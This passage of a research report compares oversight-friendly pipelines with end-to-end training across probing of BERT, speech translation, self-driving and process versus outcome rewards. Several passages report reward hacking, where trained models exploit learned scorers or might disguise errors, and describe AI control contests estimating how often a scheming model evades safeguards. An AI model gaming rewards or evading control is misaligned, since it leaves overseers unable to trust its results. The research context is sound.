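The researchers used a method called probing, which trains a small classifier, or probe, to recover a human label from a network's internal activity. They froze BERT so that it could not adapt to the test, ran annotated sentences through it, and recorded the list of numbers that each layer produced for each word. To test for semantic roles, they gave the probe only the numbers for a verb and a phrase, and trained it to name the phrase's role. Since the probe received nothing from the rest of the sentence, any information about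 the context had to come from BERT.

To find where this information appeared, they trained a series of probes. The first used only the input to BERT's first layer, the second also used the output of that layer, and so on up to layer 24. For each task, they measured how much the score rose with each added layer, then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its rise. For instance, if a score rose by 6 points at layer 2 and by 2 points at layer 10, the average would be (2 × 6 + 10 × 2) / 8 = 4.

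The averages followed the order of the old pipeline, with part-of-speech information earliest, followed by phrase structure, grammatical links between words, semantic roles and coreference. A second measure, based on which layers a probe relied on when it could use all of them, gave the same order. Information about syntax was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network.

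Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. In higher layers, after the role probe had identified Toronto as the thing "smoked", the label changed to an organisation, which is correct because Toronto here is a sports team. A strict pipeline cannot make this correction, because the stage that recognises names finishes before the role labeller begins. The order itself is also disputed. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) re-examined the evidence for a separation by layer and found it inconclusive.

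Even if the order holds, it does not show an overseer which information later steps use, as the old pipeline did. Tenney and colleagues warn that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the network uses it. The network's internal numbers may contain a word's grammatical role even though nothing later depends on it. A probe can also miss information that is there, so a negative result is also inconclusive.

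Researchers also can't correct the network through a probe. In the old pipeline, an engineer who moved "in my will" to the right place in the tree changed what the role labeller received. Editing a probe's answer doesn't change BERT's output, because BERT doesn't use that answer. To correct BERT, a researcher would have to change its internal numbers and then check that the output changed in the intended way. Strubell and colleagues' network is an intermediate case. Replacing its parse did change the roles it assigned, but only because they had reserved a place for the parse and trained the later layers to use it.

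A probe can also find only the categories that people have already labeled. Tenney and colleagues looked for part-of-speech tags, syntax trees and semantic roles because linguists had defined these categories and annotated thousands of sentences with them.

### What linguistic annotation is for now

Annotation has largely moved from building language systems to testing and analysing them. Luheng He and colleagues were already using it to analyse a network's errors in 2017. In "Sumitomo financed the acquisition from Sears", their network attached "from Sears" to "financed" instead of "acquisition". They compared such errors with the Treebank's trees, which had played no part in training the network, and found that 62% of the misplaced phrases were prepositional phrases.

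*Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) continues this line of research by examining how well models that work out each sentence's structure on their own can extend their grasp of grammar to new cases. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025), also related, argues that evaluations of language models should not treat grammar as a set of strict rules. He et al. had met a small version of this problem when human annotations broke the rule about repeated roles.

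Hand-made labels probably matter most in languages with little written text, where a model has less to learn from during pretraining. A 2025 workshop on low-resource languages included controlled tests of what multilingual models know about syntax. Annotation can also still help with training. The 2022 coreference system that gained nothing from added syntax improved a good deal when trained on several languages' datasets together, once their differing annotation schemes had been converted to a common format.

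## Does the bitter lesson apply to methods whose purpose is oversight?

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) describes a pattern across 70 years of AI research in which methods that build in human knowledge eventually lose to general methods that use more computation. The replacement of linguistic pipelines fits this pattern. The argument also seems to count against oversight by decomposition, because a recipe for splitting up a hard question is human knowledge too. But Sutton was writing about performance, and people also break up tasks so that they can check the work.

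### Sutton's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so in little more than the length of a typical research project, researchers have vastly more of it.
2. Search and learning go on improving as computation grows. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and it can even hold back further progress.
3. Time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

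Sutton concludes that general methods win in the long run by a large margin, so researchers should give systems ways to discover structure rather than the structure researchers have already discovered.

Sutton's main evidence comes from four fields. In chess, a program based on deep search and special hardware beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers once had programs look for edges or "generalized cylinders", but later turned to neural networks that build in little beyond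 convolution (applying the same filter across the whole image) and a few related assumptions.

The essay does not mention safety or whether anyone can understand the winning system. Sutton also grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". Researchers in all four fields agreed on what counted as success, such as winning the game or recognising the words, so he had no need to ask what happens when nobody can measure success.

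Sutton's essay does bear on decomposition where it says that researchers kept designing systems to work as they believed their own minds worked. He writes that the real contents of minds are far too complex for this. Ought's recipe for the iron review closely resembles how a careful reviewer would describe the job. If Sutton is right, the recipe probably omits a good deal of what an expert reviewer does, and a model trained on finished reviews may eventually do better. But the recipe would still let a reader object to an exclusion.

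### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work rather than disappearing. The designers of convolutional networks built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's architecture, plan its training and label its data. Where they leave something out, the system can fail in ways no person would. Brooks's example is a network that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, although stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

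Other objections concern the supply of computing power and the energy it uses. Some computer architects were reporting that the computing power of a single chip, which used to double in a year, would now take 20 years to double. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks concluded that a fair comparison must count everything a solution requires, including all the human ingenuity.

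The best answer to Brooks is that some kinds of human design last much longer than others. The French AI safety centre CeSIA distinguishes general improvements, which make better use of computation, from engineering that encodes knowledge of one domain. It reads the bitter lesson as a warning only against the second kind. Its example of a general improvement is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which contains no specific knowledge of language. Convolution is a weak counterexample because Sutton had already allowed for it in his essay.

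This answer works less well for labels. Brooks argued that people who put what a system should learn into its labels are building in knowledge just as much as people who design a stage. In the 800,000 step labels behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*, for example, people conveyed what counts as a valid mathematical step one judgement at a time, though nobody programmed a definition. It is unclear whether a scorer trained on those labels counts as general learning or as human knowledge, so the bitter lesson does not clearly predict what will happen to it.

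A useful test, suggested by a commenter on Brooks's post, is whether built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. In the role-labelling network of He and colleagues, the useful rule passed this test because it excluded only impossible sequences of tags, while the ban on repeated roles failed because it also excluded some correct analyses. Many oversight checks could pass, because a check can block a bad action without specifying how to do the task well.

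Brooks's demand to count total cost also matters here, although Brooks did not include checking a system's work. If a stronger system takes much longer to check, a weaker one that people can check quickly might have a lower total cost.

### Speech translation

Speech translation traditionally used a cascade, in which a speech recogniser transcribed the audio and a separate system translated the transcript. A direct system uses one network to turn the audio into translated text, with no transcript in between. The cascade has the usual weaknesses of a pipeline, since the translator receives any misheard words and does not receive the speaker's tone of voice.

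Direct systems appeared in 2016 and 2017 and caught up quickly. *Cascade versus Direct Speech Translation* (Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues, 2021) traces the gap at an annual competition in English–German translation. The best cascade led by 7.4 BLEU points in 2018, 1.6 in 2019 and 1.0 in 2020. When the 2020 entrants could segment the audio themselves, the best direct system led by 0.24.

Bentivogli and colleagues then ran both kinds of system on 550 segments of English TED talks. Professional translators listened to the audio and corrected the output, and the researchers counted the corrections per 100 words. In German, the cascade needed 28.7 and the direct system 30.2. In Italian, the figures were 25.7 and 26.1, and in Spanish 30.0 and 28.2. Only the Spanish difference was statistically significant. People could not tell the two kinds of output apart and did not prefer either.

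The transcript still helped people diagnose mistakes. Annotators could see a mishearing in a cascade's transcript but had to infer it from a direct system's translation, as when a talk mentioned "big, scary guys" and the Spanish output referred to the guys of "Big Kerry". A mishearing that produced a plausible sentence would be much harder to notice. The researchers found 506 errors from mishearing in the cascades' translations and 407 in those of the direct systems. They acknowledged that they might have slightly undercounted the direct systems' errors, but the cascades still seem to have made more.

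A shortage of data had held back direct systems. Transcribed speech and translated text were plentiful, but few recordings came with translations. *Attention-Passing Models for Robust and Data-Efficient End-to-End Speech Translation* (2019) found that a direct model outperformed a cascade of similar design when both had all the training data, but not when they had only part of it.

After 2021, cascades regained their lead over direct systems. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) reports that cascades beat direct systems at the 2024 and 2025 competitions, especially when they combined a strong speech recogniser with a large language model as the translator. Papi and colleagues also tested 12 cascades, four direct systems and six speech language models (large language models that accept audio) on 16 benchmarks. The cascades were the most reliable overall, and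 the older direct systems did worse than both other groups.

Sutton's argument partly explains this comeback. Developers had put enormous amounts of computation into models that read text. A cascade's intermediate stage was already text, so it could use one of these models immediately, an advantage that parse trees did not offer.

The cascades' lead may not last. Comparing different systems mixes the effect of the architecture with the quality of the components, so Papi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Omni, a speech language model, with four cascades that used a text model from the same family, Qwen3. The scores below are automatic estimates of translation quality, and each row uses the best cascade on that test.

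| Test | Qwen3-Omni | Best Qwen3 cascade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 93.1 | +1.3 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | +1.4 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 88.3 | −0.6 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 84.8 | +0.4 |
| European Parliament, from English | 91.8 | 91.7 | +0.1 |
| European Parliament, into English | 87.4 | 87.9 | −0.5 |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | +1.3 |

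The speech language model did best on five of the seven tests, even though it was compared with three or four cascades on each. But the differences are small, all under 2 points. Papi and colleagues cite earlier work in which human judges agreed with this type of score about 90% of the time when two systems were 2 points apart.

Newer tests also tend to favour systems without a separate transcript. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (2026), Qwen3-Omni scored 0.880 for translation quality into English, compared with 0.861 and 0.852 for two cascades. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) reports an advantage for end-to-end and audio language models on Nigerian languages, and links the cascades' weakness to transcription errors that worsen in translation. Neither comparison holds the language model constant, so neither isolates the effect of removing the transcript.

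The evidence on noisy recordings conflicts. In the cascades Papi and colleagues tested, background noise often caused the speech recogniser to output words nobody had said, and the language model, which had no access to the audio, repeated or amplified the mistake. Five of the six speech language models handled noise at least as well as the cascades. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026), which also tested one of those six models, Qwen2-Audio, found that cascades did better in noise. It also found that the speech language model Ultravox behaved almost exactly like a cascade built on the same language model. Ultravox seems to transcribe internally before it answers, but it gives an overseer no transcript to read.

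### Self-driving cars

Engineers in self-driving use "end-to-end" more loosely than this report does. They often apply it to any system whose parts they train jointly, even if some parts also have their own targets.

The traditional design for self-driving cars has separate models for detecting objects, tracking them, mapping the road, predicting how everything will move and planning a path. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, objected that such models lose information between stages and accumulate errors. They also called the opposite design, in which one network plans a path directly from camera images, "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability", especially on busy city streets.

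Their own system, UniAD, keeps the stages but trains them to serve the planner. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this a conceptual turning point. The stages mainly exchange "queries" instead of boxes drawn around objects. Each query is a list of learned numbers representing something like a car or a lane. A query can carry more information than a box, which helps later stages compensate for earlier errors. UniAD still produces outputs a person can read, including tracked objects, lanes, predicted movements and a map of which squares of ground will be occupied at each moment.

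The occupancy map directly affects the driving. The planner first proposes a path, p, and the system then looks for an adjusted path, q, with the lowest cost:

cost(q) = a × (distance between q and p)² + b × (penalty for nearing occupied squares)

The penalty is summed over the time steps of the planned path, and the constants a and b set the balance between following the proposal and avoiding obstacles. An engineer can read both the occupancy map and the drawn lanes. Correcting the map could change the final path, because the penalty is calculated from it. Correcting a drawn lane would not, because the next stage receives the query behind the lane rather than the drawing.

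The performance evidence for joint training is encouraging but limited. *UniTeD* (2026) reports that a later system gained 2.8 points on a driving benchmark when its developers trained perception and planning together instead of separately. UniAD's own tests were less demanding. According to *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024), UniAD was evaluated only in "open-loop" tests, which compare a system's plans with recorded driving, so the other cars never react to what the system does.

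Waymo makes a similar compromise in its commercial driverless taxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the components of its model exchange learned numerical representations and can all be trained together. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and road elements, which Waymo uses to check the car's plans as it drives, run simulations efficiently and give feedback during training. A separate layer in the car verifies each planned path.

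Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) endorses part of Sutton's argument. The company replaced many specialised modules with fewer, larger models so that data, "rather than brittle human priors", would determine what is relevant. But it refuses to use a single network that turns pixels into steering commands, because people would find its decisions hard to understand. A separate layer checks every path against physical limits and traffic laws, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This layer also uses AI, so people may not be able to read it like a list of rules.

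Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, made the stronger claim in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that purely end-to-end systems cannot meet Waymo's safety standard at the company's scale. Waymo's post gives no test results for such systems. The company also has an interest in the claim because, as Axios notes, the standards it wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, interprets the earlier post as an attempt to build trust after Waymo cars were involved in the deaths of several pets.

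Tesla made the opposite choice when it scrapped its separate modules for an end-to-end design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company had used modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but had found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Much the same difficulty had led Ought to favour supervising the process, whereas Tesla responded by specifying less by hand and letting the network learn more.

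### When end-to-end training displaces a stage

The linguistic pipelines and these two fields suggest five conditions that make a stage easier to displace. The table compares a stage that researchers dropped, one that has lasted longer than expected and one that a company has deliberately kept.

| Condition | Parse tree in role labelling | Transcript in speech translation | Waymo's objects and road elements |
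|---|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes are cheap to label | Partly: experts still labelled the roles | No: few recordings came with translations | Partly: driving data is plentiful, but dangerous events are rare |
| The stage matters only through the final score | Yes | Yes, unless someone also wants the transcript | No: simulation and training feedback use it |
| People fixed its format | Yes | Yes, but language models are trained on the same format | Yes, but learned representations accompany it |
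| Later stages cannot repair its errors | Largely | Largely: the translator cannot hear the audio | Less so: later parts receive other information too |
| Nobody needs to read it | Yes, once the system works | Usually | No: Waymo uses it for safety checks |

The conditions are a matter of degree, and people can change some of them without removing the stage. Speech researchers, for example, gave translation models several possible transcripts instead of one, or trained them on transcripts with errors to make them more robust. According to Bentivogli and colleagues, developers of the leading cascades preferred the second approach because it was simpler to build and maintain.

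A fixed format can also help a stage survive. A transcript loses the speaker's tone, but it lets the system use what a language model has learned from text. Chains of thought and answers to sub-questions are usually text too, so oversight methods that rely on them may have the same advantage, at least while models remain strongest at text.

Tesla's engineers found their modules useful to read and still gave them up, which suggests that the need to read a stage's output only weakly protects the stage from removal. At Waymo, a simulator and an automated critic, among others, regularly use the readable outputs, so removing them would disrupt more than debugging. But these conditions come from a handful of cases whose results were already known, so they are more useful as questions to ask about oversight methods than for predicting whether those methods will survive.

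### Questions for the three families

Whether the bitter lesson applies to rewarding steps depends largely on the task. A developer can easily check the final answer to many mathematics problems, but not the final answer to a long-term policy question. It also matters whether anyone reads the step scores after training, because if a step scorer serves only to raise the number of right answers, a better outcome reward could replace it. The step format seems less restrictive than a parse tree, because the model chooses its own steps. But if the scorer multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct, as in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, one bad step could give a low score to a solution that later corrects the mistake.

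Factored cognition is meant for questions whose final answers are hard to check, so easily obtained outcome labels should be less of a threat to it. Errors that nobody can repair may be a greater risk. Someone who sees only one sub-question is like a translator working from a transcript without hearing the audio. If an earlier answer is subtly wrong, perhaps no one has enough context to notice. A fixed decomposition may also leave out something important, while a system that chooses its own decomposition may produce parts that people find harder to follow.

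For scaffolded agents, the answers probably differ from one part of the scaffold to another. A developer can often easily tell whether a program passes its tests, and can train a model on that result without specifying the steps. A hand-written plan might then add little. A tool that holds an irreversible action until someone approves it has a purpose beyond the final score, because it can prevent harm even when it slows the agent down. The answers also depend on whether the scaffold restricts what the model can see or lets it go back to the original files and correct an earlier mistake, and on whether people read the approval requests.

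### Outcomes that nobody can score

Success is easier to measure in Sutton's examples than in many of the tasks for which people want oversight. A Go program can improve through self-play because the rules determine who won. A program that writes thirty-year forecasts gets no such feedback in time to be useful. More computation would let it produce more forecasts, but would not by itself show which were right. The history of end-to-end training mostly concerns tasks with usable scores, so it gives little direct evidence about tasks without them.

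Defenders of the bitter lesson can reply that developers train one general model on whatever they can measure, and people then use it for tasks that lack a score. Translation offers some support for this, since Papi and colleagues note that large language models can translate well without translation-specific training. If skill in mathematics and programming carries over to policy analysis in the same way, the general model may become the obvious choice there too. A system that decomposes the work would have to compete for developers' attention, and they would still tend to choose the system that scored best on the tasks they could measure.

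This reply is persuasive about what developers will build, but less so about whether the result will be good. Somebody must still find out whether the skill has carried over, which is hard to measure on a task without reliable scores. A general model could get the top score on every available benchmark and become the standard tool for policy analysis while its users still could not tell sound advice from advice that only seemed sound. The bitter lesson would then have correctly predicted which method won, but the need for oversight would be greater than before.

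Self-driving is an intermediate case because engineers can score ordinary driving, but the worst events are so rare that a high average score may reveal little about them. Waymo and Tesla could both collect large amounts of driving data, yet they reached different conclusions about whether to keep readable stages. Scores alone did not settle the question, and the companies' incentives and regulators may strongly influence which approach lasts.

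### The "sweet lesson"

Another response is to accept Sutton's argument and design safety methods that improve with more computation, as *The Sweet Lesson*, a post on AI safety, proposes. One of its examples is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Longer debates should make people more confident that the training encourages honesty. Another example is AI control, in which one team tries to make a model cause harm despite the safeguards while another defends against it. Running this contest for longer should give a better estimate of how often a scheming model would succeed.

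In the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, AI researcher Noam Brown presented a similar view on behalf of his colleague Stephen McAleer, who argues that alignment needs techniques that scale with the computation used for reinforcement learning. Brown noted some disagreements with this view. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* argues that some safety problems will shrink as models become more capable, so researchers should concentrate on those that greater capability will not solve. For decomposition, the question is whether greater capability alone will make models easier to oversee.

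More computation helps only if the method is heading towards a safe result. *The Sweet Lesson* makes this a requirement. A reader's comment on it gives an example of what can go wrong. When developers train a model to score highly on a learned reward model, the measured reward keeps rising, but beyond some point the true quality falls because the model has learned to exploit the reward. A larger reward model reduces the problem. Extra computation can therefore help or harm, depending on how developers divide it between the judging system and the system being judged.

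Decomposition that relies on people to inspect every part has a weakness, because computation has become much cheaper but an hour of a person's attention has not. If an AI system produces a hundred times as many steps, a person who reads at the same speed will see a much smaller share of them. A decomposition with a fixed set of questions also gains little from extra computation once each question has a good answer. One that can add sub-questions, or check the same answer in several ways, has more room to improve.

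Waymo has already automated much of the reading. Its Critic, an AI system that looks for poor driving, examines the millions of miles Waymo's cars travel each week and tens of billions of simulated miles, leaving engineers to concentrate on the hardest cases. Waymo warns that without a good critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework". But according to an earlier Waymo account, the driver, the simulator and the critic are all built from the same foundation model. If that model has a blind spot, all three could share it, and running the critic over more miles might not reveal it.

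## Has rewarding each reasoning step kept up with rewarding only the answer?

Rewarding each step has kept up with rewarding only the answer as a way of choosing among finished solutions but, on the public evidence, not as a way of training the models that write them. In 2023, a model that scored each step gave the best results in OpenAI's tests on competition mathematics, but in 2025 DeepSeek trained a leading reasoning model mainly by checking its final answers. Researchers have since returned to judging steps for tasks such as mathematical proof, which often have no short answer to check. Trained models now usually do the judging, and people label fewer of the steps.

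### Two scores for one solution

An outcome reward gives a whole solution one number, such as 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. A process reward gives a number to every step. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines it as the probability, according to the scoring model, that a step contains no error:

r(t) = P(step t has no error, given the question and steps 1 to t)

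solution score = r(1) × r(2) × … × r(T)

Suppose a scorer gives the four steps of a solution 0.99, 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97, which multiply to about 0.56. The final answer may still be right, either because the third step is sound but unusual or because a later step makes up for its mistake. The outcome reward would then be 1. The step scores rate the solution lower, but they also identify the third step as the one to check.

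Multiplying the step scores gives long solutions low scores, so a developer may prefer the lowest step score, 0.60 in the example. Lightman and colleagues tried both rules and got their best results from multiplying.

Developers use these scores for selection or for training. In selection, a model writes many solutions and the scorer picks one. The scorer's mistakes do limited damage because the model has not been trained on its scores. In training, the scores change the model, which drifts towards whatever scores well, including anything the scorer overrates. Step scoring's early successes came largely from selection, and most of the later doubts concern training.

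### School mathematics, 2022

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. Both versions started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For the outcome version, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. For the process version, they trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people. At test time, each version wrote 96 solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer.

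The outcome version got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the process version 22.3%, a small difference. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the outcome version's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the process version's. One solution reached the correct answer of 12 face masks after stating that there are "2 days in a day". These reasoning figures are rough. When both annotators had to object, the rates were 7.9% for the outcome version and 4.8% for the process version. When one objection was enough, they were 31.7% and 18.0%.

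Outcome supervision also needed far less human-supplied text, between one and four tokens (word fragments) per question, while the written solutions ran to hundreds. Anyone who wanted only right answers therefore had little reason to supervise the steps.

Uesato and colleagues then trained scorers, one on final answers and another on 9,856 human step labels. The answer-trained scorer's predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels, the kind it had trained on, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspected that recognising a bad step was easier for the scorer than working out the answer.

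Training the writer against the answer-trained scorer cut final-answer errors to 12.7% and reasoning errors to 3.4%, compared with 12.9% and 3.8% for the step-trained scorer. In both cases, the writer had first learned from human-written solutions. Without that start, training against the answer-trained scorer still got the error rates down to 13.8% and 5.5%. Human step labels therefore added nothing measurable on these problems, although the researchers warned that mathematics might be a special case because wrong steps there seldom lead to right answers.

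### The 800,000 labels

The case for step labels looked much stronger a year later. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4-based models and the harder MATH benchmark of competition-style problems. They collected 800,000 step labels across 75,000 solutions. Labellers mostly saw solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the scorer must have rated at least one step in each incorrectly. They stopped labelling at the first error. The labels gave the scorer the location of a mistake, whereas a wrong final answer would have indicated only that one existed.

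The step scorer picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, with up to 1,860 candidates per problem. It beat both an outcome-trained scorer and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the step scorer got 72.9% right, the outcome scorer 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

The two scorers had learned from different solutions, and the outcome scorer had about ten times as many. For a fairer comparison, the team trained smaller scorers on identical solutions, using the large step scorer in place of human labellers. Step supervision did better at every amount of data they tried. The team attributed the near-tie in the DeepMind study to its small number of step labels.

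An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues proposed that process supervision had a negative tax, at least in mathematics. It rewarded reasoning that people endorsed and produced more right answers, so developers might adopt it out of self-interest. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the gain at about 8% over outcome supervision, roughly what eight times as much pretraining computation would have produced. The fine-tuning used only about 0.001% of the pretraining computation, though that figure excludes the labellers' time.

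But the result came entirely from selecting among solutions. The team called improving the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning a natural next step. They did not yet know what performance penalty, if any, this would bring, or whether the finding would extend beyond mathematics.

### DeepSeek's turn to final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek did that without a scorer for individual reasoning steps. During training, its R1-Zero model wrote 16 solutions to each question. A program determined the reward for correctness by comparing mathematical answers with a key and running code against test cases. The only other reward was for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

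The training method compares each solution with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and, for simplicity, the reward is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes everything in the correct solutions more probable, including false starts, and everything in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

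This crude method raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The model's solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although DeepSeek had not rewarded it for doing so. The company had suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model, which is very close to Sutton's argument. Scale also mattered, since the same approach had failed to produce meaningful gains in DeepSeek's smaller models.

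DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and lists three objections to them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, because models may label steps poorly and people cannot label enough of them. Finally, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning well. Retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

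The objection about hacking also applies to learned scorers of final answers, and DeepSeek avoided those too for reasoning tasks. Its experience is therefore better evidence that exact checks work better than learned scorers than that rewarding answers works better than rewarding steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives no figures for the failed attempts and acknowledges that others might succeed. It also reports that step scorers were good at ranking finished solutions, which fits OpenAI's result, but DeepSeek judged their benefit in large-scale training to be small for the computation required.

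Judging steps has probably become harder since 2023, because reasoning models often write a wrong line, then abandon it and start again, and multiplying step scores lowers the solution's score even when the error is corrected. A rule could excuse abandoned lines, but the scorer would have to identify them, and training would reward the model for making its errors look abandoned.

DeepSeek did reward the reasoning itself in one respect when it trained R1, the model it built for general use. R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly lower performance. For general requests, which have no answer key, it used models trained to score helpfulness and safety. It applied these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final round of training, because longer use of the preference-based reward could lead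 to reward hacking.

### Step scorers that had learned to score answers

Part of the trouble was that many step scorers had never learned to judge steps. Human labels are expensive, so researchers often estimate them by having a model continue a partial solution several times and treating the latest step as good if the continuations reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) showed that this method can fail badly.

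The method measures whether the model can still reach the correct answer after a step, not whether the step is true. In the triangle example, the model wrote 16 for the third side and still reached the correct perimeter, so an estimated label could mark that false line as correct. A sound step on a hard problem is sometimes marked wrong because no continuation reaches the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources and tested each version in two ways. In the first test, the model chose the best of eight solutions, and its scores were averaged across seven mathematics benchmarks. In the second, ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there was none. ProcessBench is scored by F1, which combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones.

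| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations from each step | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judgements by a larger language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels from OpenAI's dataset | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The three scorers ranked in opposite orders on the two tests. The one trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and, by a small margin, the worst at choosing answers. None of the three chose answers as well as a simple majority vote, which got 66.2%.

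The standard test had been choosing among solutions, where a scorer gets credit for picking a right answer even when the reasoning is flawed. A scorer that judges each step strictly may reject such a solution and lose a point. Several published step scorers gave the last step the lowest score in a solution more than 40% of the time. The last step usually contains the answer, so these scorers were behaving much like outcome scorers.

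The team got better results by keeping only the examples where the continuations and the language model agreed on the location of the error, which discarded about 60% of the data. A 72-billion-parameter scorer trained on the remaining examples chose right answers 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the team's outcome scorer of the same size. On ProcessBench, which tests how well a model finds errors, it scored 78.3 and the outcome scorer scored 38.9. Learning to judge steps made the model about twice as good at finding errors but barely changed its ability to pick answers.

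### When final answers contain enough information

These experiments don't show whether outcome data lack something that step data contain or whether training methods use outcome data poorly. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue for the second explanation under certain conditions.

In their model, each of H steps earns a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of those rewards. Step data list every reward, while outcome data give only the total. A learner can search for the step rewards whose totals best fit the observed ones, much as a shopper could work out the price of each item from enough receipts that show only the amount paid. Their theorem says that when the learner uses these estimated rewards to predict how well a policy (a way of choosing steps) will do, the error is, with high probability, at most about

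H^1.5 × √(C × log(N/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of solutions in the data, N is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Doubling the number of steps requires eight times as much data to keep the same guarantee. The amount of data needed therefore grows quickly with length, but not exponentially.

C measures coverage as the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, between how often the new policy gets there and how often the policy behind the data did. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two choices at each, the situation does not depend on earlier choices, and the data come from choosing at random. A new policy that always makes the first choice does so twice as often as the data at each step, so C is 2. Earlier reasoning suggested comparing whole paths, which would give a ratio of 2^20, or about a million. Jia and colleagues'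 main achievement was to show that the smaller ratio is enough.

The theorem assumes that the data are independent samples from one policy, that the true rewards are among those the learner considers, and that the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. C must also stay manageable, which is difficult with language models. Researchers usually treat everything written so far as the current situation, so only one path leads to any complete solution. In the 20-step example, this makes C at the last step 2^20. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is very weak unless the learner can treat differently worded texts with the same meaning as one situation.

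Even grouping texts by meaning may not be enough. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, compares long reasoning to a factory line with inspection only at the end. Each later step blurs the difference between a good early step and a bad one, so the signal in the outcome shrinks by a factor η at every step. In simplified form, the furthest step back that a learner can still judge is about

ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

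where Δ² is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 finished items, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, this comes to 47 steps, so a 50-stage process needs at least one check along the way. With η = 0.90 it is 72, and inspecting the end is enough. More data help only slowly. Ten times as many items would extend the 47 steps by about 14.

Sampling many solutions from the same starting point, as DeepSeek did, also has limits. If the correlation between their outcomes is 0.1, even an unlimited number of solutions gives no more information than ten independent ones. Emadi explains that this does not contradict Jia and colleagues' theorem, because C grows exponentially with length in the processes Emadi studies.

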